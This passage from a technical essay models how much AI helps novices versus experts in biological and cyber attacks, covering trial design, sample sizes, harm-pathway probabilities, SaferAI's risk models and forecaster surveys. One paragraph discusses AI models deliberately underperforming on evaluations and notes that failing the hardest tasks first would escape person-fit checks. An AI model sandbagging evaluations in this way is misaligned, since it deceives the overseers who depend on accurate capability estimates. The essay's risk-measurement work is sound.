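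Suppose we set the average ability in a trial of novices to θ = 0 and estimate one task's difficulty at 2. In a trial of experts, we also set the average ability to 0, and estimate the same task's difficulty at 0.5. Since the task hasn't changed, the average expert must be 1.5 units more able than the average novice. Adding 1.5 to every ability and difficulty in the expert trial puts both trials on one scale. The shared task is called an anchor.

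A single anchor task, attempted by people in both trials, is not enough to link the trials. If 40 people attempt it in each trial and about 30% succeed, the estimated shift in log-odds of success between the trials has a standard error of about 0.5. Using several anchors reduces this error and shows whether the shift is consistent across tasks. If one anchor gives a shift of 1.5 and another gives 0.3, either the conditions differed or expertise helps more on some tasks than on others. People in both trials should attempt the anchors without AI, because AI changes which tasks are hard.

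Linking the scales doesn't make the trials' estimates of b comparable. Each estimate is a difference within one trial, so adding 1.5 to everything leaves it unchanged, and b varies widely from task to task. To compare how much novices and experts gain from AI, researchers also need results with AI on the shared tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work.

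Anchors also have to stay secret. If a developer's training data includes them, a new model will do better on them without being more capable in general. Secrecy matters even more for tasks related to weapons, because publishing them could help attackers.

### What an interaction costs

Even a trial with the right groups needs many people to show whether AI helps novices more than experts. Suppose N people are split equally into four groups (novices and experts, each with and without AI). If one person's result has variance σ², each group's average has variance 4σ²/N. The estimated uplift for each skill tier is the difference between two group averages, so its variance is 8σ²/N.

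The main effect of AI is the average of the two uplifts, and the interaction is the difference between them:

Standard error of the main effect = √((8σ²/N + 8σ²/N)/4) = 2σ/√N

Standard error of the interaction = √(8σ²/N + 8σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, it takes 16 times as many.

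If every group has a 30% success rate, σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With 157 people, as in RAND's trial, the standard error is then about 7 percentage points for the main effect and 15 for the interaction. The true difference between the two uplifts would have to be about 41 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas RAND observed a difference of 13 points on the easiest chain.

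The interaction's standard error in this example is 0.70 log-odds. Experts scored 1.67 log-odds above novices on the virology test, so if AI halved the value of solo skill, novices would gain 0.84 log-odds more than experts. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires a standard error of 0.30, or about 850 people attempting one task each.

More tasks per person reduce this number a lot, especially if people work in both conditions:

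| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| One task each | about 850 |
| 20 tasks each, all with AI or all without | about 220 |
| 20 tasks each, 10 alone and 10 with AI | about 90 |

The last two rows assume that skill within each tier has a standard deviation of 1 log-odds, both alone and with AI, and that the two skills correlate at 0.5. The last design needs the fewest people because it compares each person's results with and without AI, so much of the variation in skill cancels out.

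These calculations are rough, so researchers should check them by simulation before recruiting. Riedl and Weidmann did this after the fact for an interaction in which some users gain more on hard questions and others on easy ones. They added an interaction of known size to simulated data and counted how often their analysis found it. Even with 667 people, the analysis found it reliably only if its standard deviation was at least 0.63 log-odds.

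### The AI models are few, related and soon out of date

IRT was designed for exams with many test-takers and fairly few questions, while AI benchmarks usually have few models and thousands of questions. In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested how well IRT works on data of this shape. They took question difficulties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation tools. Across 18,000 conditions, the classical tools sometimes couldn't handle benchmarks of that size. The faster tools could, but they gave unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Bulut cites their finding that estimates of question parameters are poor with 30 test-takers.

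An uplift trial might use only three models, but it doesn't need IRT to estimate their ability on its own tasks. Researchers can run each model 50 times per task and use the success rate directly. If 25 of the 50 runs succeed, the log-odds of success have a standard error of 0.28. The problem that Jiang and colleagues describe returns when a forecaster predicts how a model will do on tasks outside the trial.

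Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because many come from the same developer or were trained on similar data, and so fail on the same tasks. If the errors of 20 models correlate at 0.3 after accounting for ability and difficulty, their average is about as informative as that of three models with uncorrelated errors.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which would make the estimate of η too low. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fits IRT to answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with over 5,000 questions in total. It uses "person-fit" statistics, which check whether a test-taker's pattern of answers makes sense for their overall ability. A model that solves hard tasks and fails easy ones would stand out. But a model that deliberately failed tasks starting with the hardest would look just like a weaker model, so a normal pattern doesn't rule out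 deliberate underperformance. Refusals need to be recorded separately from failures, since an attacker may be able to get around them.

That paper is one of the closest examples of fitting such a model to harm-related data, but its data come from AI models working without human users. As of early December 2026, no one has published a joint response model for biological or cyber harm.

Meanwhile, the models in the existing human data are falling behind. Epoch AI puts the recent rise in the best score on its index at 14 points a year:

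| Where the model appears | Model | Index score | Points below Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl and Weidmann's data | Llama-3.1-8B | 115 | 47 |
| Riedl and Weidmann's data | GPT-4o | 129 | 34 |
| A leading model shortly before the biology trials | o3 | 147 | 15 |
| RAND's trial | GPT-5 | 150 | 12 |
| RAND's retest | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 8 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, the highest on the index when it came out.

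Extending a trend from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 means extrapolating 34 points beyond a dataset whose two models are only 13 points apart. Even if b rose in a straight line and had a standard error of 0.2 for each of those two models, the forecast for Claude Fable 5 would have a standard error of 0.86. With a central forecast of a 73% success rate, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 94%.

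A straight line is itself doubtful over that distance. It breaks down if users switch from chatbots to agents, as RAND's retest suggests, or if the AI can already do the task almost every time. It's also unreliable if the new model's index score comes mostly from skills the task doesn't need. Interpolating between tested models is much safer, so a trial should include the strongest model available, even though that model will soon be out of date.

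### Scarce experts and willing volunteers

METR's account of running the laboratory trial shows how hard it is to keep up with new AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. However, most of the costs were fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money and proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between.

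METR notes that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define for novel research than for an established protocol. The smaller tier limits how precisely a trial can estimate the interaction. In the design where everyone does 10 tasks alone and 10 with AI, a trial with only 10 experts could not get the standard error below 0.44, however many novices it recruited. But the tiers don't have to be equal, since 30 experts and 90 novices give the same precision as 45 of each.

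People called "experts" can have very different skills. A virologist who works with cells every day and one who analyses sequences on a computer may have the same degree, but they would perform very differently in a laboratory. Researchers can estimate each person's θ from results instead of job titles if everyone does some tasks alone.

Having language models play the novices would be cheaper, but current evidence is discouraging. Truong and colleagues report that when language models imitated programming students, the abilities simulated by the best model had a correlation of only about 0.36 with the students' real abilities. Models trained mostly on correct code have trouble reproducing beginners' mistakes.

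Volunteers also differ from attackers in ways a larger sample can't fix. An attacker may persist for months, recruit help or already work in a suitable laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats lone actors, organised groups and insiders separately for this reason, and recommends reporting uplift by type of user. METR notes that trials may underestimate real-world risk if participants are slow to learn how to use the AI, or if useful tools appear months after a model's release. On the other hand, volunteers get a working laboratory and don't have to hide what they are doing. No ethical trial can measure these differences, so a forecaster has to try a range of values for them.

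### A feasible trial

A trial of about the same size as the existing ones could estimate the interaction on written and computer tasks. It would have 90 novices, 30 people with some technical training and 30 experts. Each would attempt 20 tasks from a pool of 40, 8 alone and 4 with each of three AI models, in random order. If each task took an hour, the experts would work 600 hours in total.

The task pool should range from easy to hard and include tasks the AI models solve alone and tasks they don't. Several tasks should come from a test with existing results for novices and experts, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, to serve as anchors. Graders should score planning, troubleshooting and execution separately where a task involves more than one, so that the "both needed" rule can also be tested.

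One of the AI models should be downloadable, so that later trials can use the same version. GLM-5.2, which scores 152 on Epoch AI's index, would be a candidate. The second model could be a weaker one, and the third the strongest available. Before the trial, researchers would run each model 50 times on every task. With 150 people, the difference in b between two models would have a standard error of about 0.13 log-odds.

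This design wouldn't work for laboratory tasks, since five of them took eight weeks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Researchers could instead run a smaller laboratory study and observe how people carry out a plan. The Los Alamos pilot was too small for significant results, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that direct observation has value beyond testing hypotheses.

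With so few experts, the analysis would probably be Bayesian, combining the data with a prior, a stated range of plausible values for each parameter. For the interaction coefficient c, a reasonable prior has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts the additive rule (c = 0) and a handoff (c = −1) each one standard deviation from the mean. Researchers should repeat the analysis with other priors, as Riedl and Weidmann did. If an estimate moves with its prior, the data haven't determined it.

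The researchers should also release the result of every attempt, with sensitive task details removed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for AI benchmarks in *Position*. This matters because faulty data can distort the estimates. In Bulut's study, including two runs with faulty task-level files would have raised the estimated variance of the match between model and scaffold more than fivefold.

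The main result would be the experts' gain from AI minus the novices' gain, in log-odds. If experts start 1.67 above novices, the rules predict:

| Rule | Experts' gain minus novices' gain |
|---|---|
| Additive | 0 |
| AI halves the value of solo skill | −0.84 |
| Handoff | −1.67 |

Under "both needed", the difference can be positive or negative. It was +0.78 in the earlier example where AI raised everyone's chance of a sound plan from 30% to 90%.

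The standard error would be about 0.30, so under the additive rule the observed difference should fall between −0.6 and +0.6 in 95% of trials. A difference outside that range would count against the additive model if it appeared on both easy and hard tasks and wasn't due to a floor or ceiling. The strongest evidence against the model would be experts clearly beating novices when neither group has AI but only matching them when both do, because no change of scale could explain that. A difference near zero would be weaker evidence for the additive model. It would rule out a handoff, but AI could still be reducing the value of solo skill by as much as a third.

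## From single steps to a whole harm pathway

A trial like this would show how likely a certain kind of user is to complete a single task with a certain AI. A serious attack usually takes several tasks, and failing at any one of them can end it. For one attacker working with one AI model, the chance of completing the whole pathway is the product of the chances at each step:

P(pathway) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

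Each p is the chance of success at a step, given that all earlier steps have succeeded. In the additive model, the log-odds of p are θ − d + b. The attacker's skill θ is the same at every step, while each step has its own difficulty d and AI contribution b.

### Small gains multiply

Suppose a pathway has four equally hard steps and a novice's log-odds are −1 at each of them. The numbers are again invented:

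| | Chance at each step | Chance of completing the pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 27% | 0.5% |
| AI adds 1.5 log-odds at every step | 62% | 15% |
| AI adds 1.5 at three steps and nothing at the fourth | 62%, 62%, 62%, 27% | 6.5% |

When the AI helps at every step, it raises the chance of success about 2.3-fold per step and 29-fold for the whole pathway. So an effect too small to detect in a trial of single tasks can still matter over a whole pathway. A 1.25-fold rise, like the one for cell culture in the laboratory trial, would compound to about 2.4-fold over four such steps.

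A single step without AI help cuts the novice's chance of completing the pathway by more than half. As under the "both needed" rule, it also caps that chance, here at 27%, however good the AI is at the other three steps. If the unhelped step were harder, with log-odds of −3, the novice's chance would be about 1% and could never exceed 5%.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to biology. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where the main barrier is information, and AI models already do very well on some of these tests. The later stages depend more on materials and hands-on skill, and there are few agreed ways to measure how much AI helps with them. Large gains at the early stages may therefore barely change the product across all stages.

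They qualify this by noting that laboratory automation may weaken the physical barriers and that some stages can be completed by more than one route. In the example, a second, independent route with the same 27% chance of success would raise the chance of completing the unhelped step to 47%, and the chance of completing the whole pathway from 6.5% to 11%. Anterola and colleagues don't give a figure for the biological pathway as a whole because they consider the evidence too thin.

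### One AI and one user at every step

The calculation so far treats b as known. Suppose a forecaster thinks b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5, so the average is still 1.5.

If b has the same value at all four steps, the novice completes the pathway 2% of the time when b is 0.5 and 45% of the time when b is 2.5, for an average of 23%. But a forecaster who handles each step separately would average the two possible chances for a single step, 38% and 82%, to get 60%, then raise that to the fourth power to get 13%.

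The two answers differ because the second calculation lets the AI be weak at one step and strong at the next as if by separate coin tosses. All four contributions are then high together only one time in 16, instead of one time in two. The more steps there are, the more this matters:

| Number of steps | Same b at every step | Separate b at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 41% | 36% |
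| 4 | 23% | 13% |
| 8 | 10% | 1.6% |

The steps likely share much of this uncertainty. An AI that gives clear and correct advice at the first step will probably do so at the third, and a user with high collaborative skill κ brings that skill to every step.

Each success is therefore evidence about the steps that follow. In the example, the forecaster starts with a 60% chance for the first step. If the novice succeeds, the higher value of b becomes more likely, and the chance for the second step rises to 68%. With continued success, it rises to 74% for the third and 78% for the fourth. Multiplying the four chances gives a 23% chance of completing all four steps. The chance rises after the first success because that success shows that the AI is probably one of the more helpful ones, not because it makes the second step easier.

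Nuclear engineers have the same problem when several identical parts share one uncertain failure rate. They call it the state-of-knowledge correlation, and EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, has published guidance on handling it in risk calculations.

In practice, uncertainty about b is probably only partly shared across steps, since the biology trials found very different values for different tasks. If half the variance is shared by all steps and half is specific to each step, the example gives about 18%.

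The effect is reversed for alternative routes. If the AI helps with two routes to the same goal, at least one succeeds 79% of the time when b is the same for both, and 84% of the time when the two values are independent. The probability is lower with a shared b because a weak AI is likely to fail on both routes.

The calculation can be extended from one attacker to a population by working out the whole pathway for each skill level and then averaging the results. Averaging at each step would repeat the same mistake.

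### Retries, hidden errors and detection

Steps can affect each other even if the forecaster knows exactly how good the AI and the user are.

Retries change the result most. If the novice gets three independent attempts at each step, the chance of completing the pathway is 14% alone and 80% with AI. Both are much higher than before, but the AI now multiplies the chance of success by about 6 instead of 29. With unlimited attempts, the novice always completes the pathway eventually, so the AI only reduces the average number of attempts, from about 15 to about 6.

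Real retries are seldom independent. A novice who failed because of a misunderstanding will probably fail again unless the AI or something else corrects it.

When attackers can easily retry a step, the time, effort or expertise it requires may matter more than the chance of success at the first try. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They analysed more than 12,000 cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the stages that required the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They propose measuring how much an AI reduces those requirements.

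The time needed for each step adds up, whereas the probabilities of success multiply. If three steps take 10 days each and a fourth takes 70, an AI that did the first three instantly would save 30 days, while one that only halved the time for the fourth would save 35.

An attacker may also complete a step but leave a flaw that makes later steps harder. Suppose half of the novice's successes at the first step have a flaw that lowers the log-odds of success at each later step by 1. The novice's chance of completing the pathway with AI then falls from 15% to about 9%. A trial that records only success or failure at each step would miss the flaw, and one that gives everyone flawless earlier work at the start of each step would also miss its effect on later steps.

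Detection can end an attack at any point and prevents retries. If defenders have a 10% chance of stopping the attacker at each of the four steps, the 15% falls to about 10%. The chances of detection at each step are also linked, because a careless attacker leaves traces at every step and an alert defender makes all the later steps harder.

Testing a whole chain at once avoids estimating most of these links. Anterola and colleagues rely on such a test for cyberattacks. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 runs. However, the test measures the AI working alone, and they found no comparable standardised test in biology that outsiders can repeat.

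### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published an unusually detailed attempt to put numbers on harm pathways. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack. Each of the nine risk models multiplies four quantities:

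Expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, then multiplied the chances of success for the remaining tactics. Where an attacker could try several techniques and needed only one to work, they used the "either suffices" formula.

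Each risk model also sets the attacker's level, on RAND's scale from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states). The scenarios include phishing at OC1, ransomware attacks on small and large companies at OC3, infrastructure sabotage at OC4 and espionage at OC5.

The researchers first estimated every quantity for attackers without AI, using incident data and case studies. A specialist reviewed each baseline. To check that such reviews work, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.

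The researchers measured AI ability with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and described an AI by the hardest one it could solve. They could then ask an expert how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to succeed at a particular step with an AI that solves every task up to a given one.

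They put these questions to nine cybersecurity specialists, out of 43 they had approached. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then answer again. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. This took so much work that the study covered only one scenario, ransomware against a small company, which required 50 estimates from each expert.

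For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from simulated experts, which were five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with different professional backgrounds. One human specialist checked their answers for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences also multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

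The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible annual damage.

By these estimates, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and a hypothetical AI that could solve both benchmarks completely increased it further. Which of the four quantities contributed most to the increase differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. AI tended to help most with three attack steps, initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (doing the final damage), but this varied a lot.

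In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder such attackers. But part of the reduction is an artefact of the method, because their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very high values.

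Murray and colleagues found the largest increase in risk for phishing by amateurs, but otherwise no clear relation between an attacker's level and the increase. This is weak evidence on whether AI helps novices or experts more, because targets and methods also differ between levels and nearly all of the estimates come from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

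The benchmarks have also quickly become outdated. The study used a score of 55% on Cybench to represent the best AI of the time. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark as too easy to be a useful indicator.

### How far the method keeps the steps linked

Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves part of the link between steps. Suppose one expert is sure that b is 0.5 and another is sure that it is 2.5. In the four-step example, this method gives the correct 23%, while averaging their answers step by step would give 13%. But the computer draws separately for each step from that expert's range, so if both experts were unsure which of the two values was right, the result would still be 13%.

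Murray and colleagues argue that basing every step on the same benchmark score also helps to capture the link between steps. It captures the part that comes from the AI's own ability, η. But two AI models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they help a person, and the same uncertainty affects every step.

They also asked experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. This is enough if the experts understand that reaching a step means having cleared all the steps before it. In the example, an expert who thought only about the previous step would answer 60% for the first step and 68% for each of the next three, which multiplies to 19% instead of 23%.

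Anterola and colleagues reuse much of SaferAI's method. Their cyber calculation leaves out the correlation between steps and uses step probabilities that don't depend on the attacker's tier. In their biological pathway, they make each step's probability depend on the attacker's tier and on success at all earlier steps, to account for shared laboratory skill. This approach is correct in principle, but it works only if experts raise their estimates from one step to the next, as in the sequence from 60% to 78%. Anterola and colleagues say it is unsettled whether such estimates capture the dependence.

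The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes a more direct solution, which is to model a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a separate variable linked to every step it affects. They left this out of the cyber models for simplicity. A fitted joint response model could supply this variable, since the simulation could draw κ and the shared part of b once per simulated attack and use them at every step, with θ held fixed.

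### Which judgments a fitted model could replace

The question SaferAI put to its experts is very close to what a joint response model calculates. The attacker's level corresponds to θ, the hardest benchmark task to η, and the step to d. A fitted model could therefore replace some of the experts' judgments, but only in one part of the risk calculation:

| Input | Could a fitted response model supply it? |
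|---|---|
| Chance that a novice or technical user succeeds at a step | Yes, if people in a trial attempted similar tasks |
| Chance that a top state team succeeds | No, because such teams won't take part in trials |
| Chance of escaping detection | Only if the trial includes active defenders |
| Attempts per year | In part, since trials can measure how long an attempt takes |
| Number of attackers and their intent | No |
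| Damage per successful attack | No |

Murray and colleagues agree that controlled uplift studies would be the ideal source for such estimates, but object that they are expensive, impossible to run for some attackers, and limited to AI systems that already exist. A response model could partly address the last objection by forecasting a new AI's effect from its benchmark results, though the forecast becomes very uncertain when the new AI is far stronger than those in the trial.

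The number of attackers is especially hard to replace, because it may depend on the chance of success. More people will presumably try an attack that usually works. If AI doubled the chance of success and this doubled the number of attempts, expected damage would quadruple. SaferAI's models don't include this link. AI that helps novices past the first step, as in RAND's cyber trial, might also bring in people who would otherwise never have started. A trial can't count them, because it recruits its own participants.

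Trials could also check experts' predictions. The SaferAI team hopes to register predictions before future cyber uplift studies and compare them with the results. The Forecasting Research Institute has already run a survey of this kind for biology.

### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the institute's survey of 77 people about the trial by Hong and colleagues. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Before the results came out, they predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

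| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents overestimated how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. Virologists were furthest off, though the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. Perhaps people who do such work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. If so, that would be a problem for any method that asks specialists to estimate a novice's chance of success at each step.

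Survey respondents also estimated the chance of the final harm directly, instead of step by step. They were asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Estimates of novices' ability to complete a longer virus-making protocol fell more.

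Respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer AI models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a five-fold uplift, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. Parry and colleagues describe this as a two-fold increase. If half of the participants succeeded, the median would be 1.3%.

Gains multiply along a pathway, so a five-fold rise in novices' laboratory success raises the risk from novices five-fold if nothing else changes. The overall risk only doubles because the outbreaks in question also include laboratory accidents and releases by trained people, which depend little on novices' skill.

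The answers fit quite well with a simple split of the risk, in which 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% come from attackers whose success rises in proportion to the trial's result, and the other 0.2 points stay the same. A five-fold rise then gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 = 0.7%, as in the survey. A ten-fold rise, from 5% to 50%, gives 1.2%, close to the survey's 1.3%. The respondents may have reasoned differently, and medians can hide large disagreements. A strong result would also give them evidence about what AI can do for more skilled people, so the two-fold figure doesn't isolate the effect of novices' skill.

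The respondents also did not expect a five-fold uplift soon. After they saw the 2025 results, their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat.
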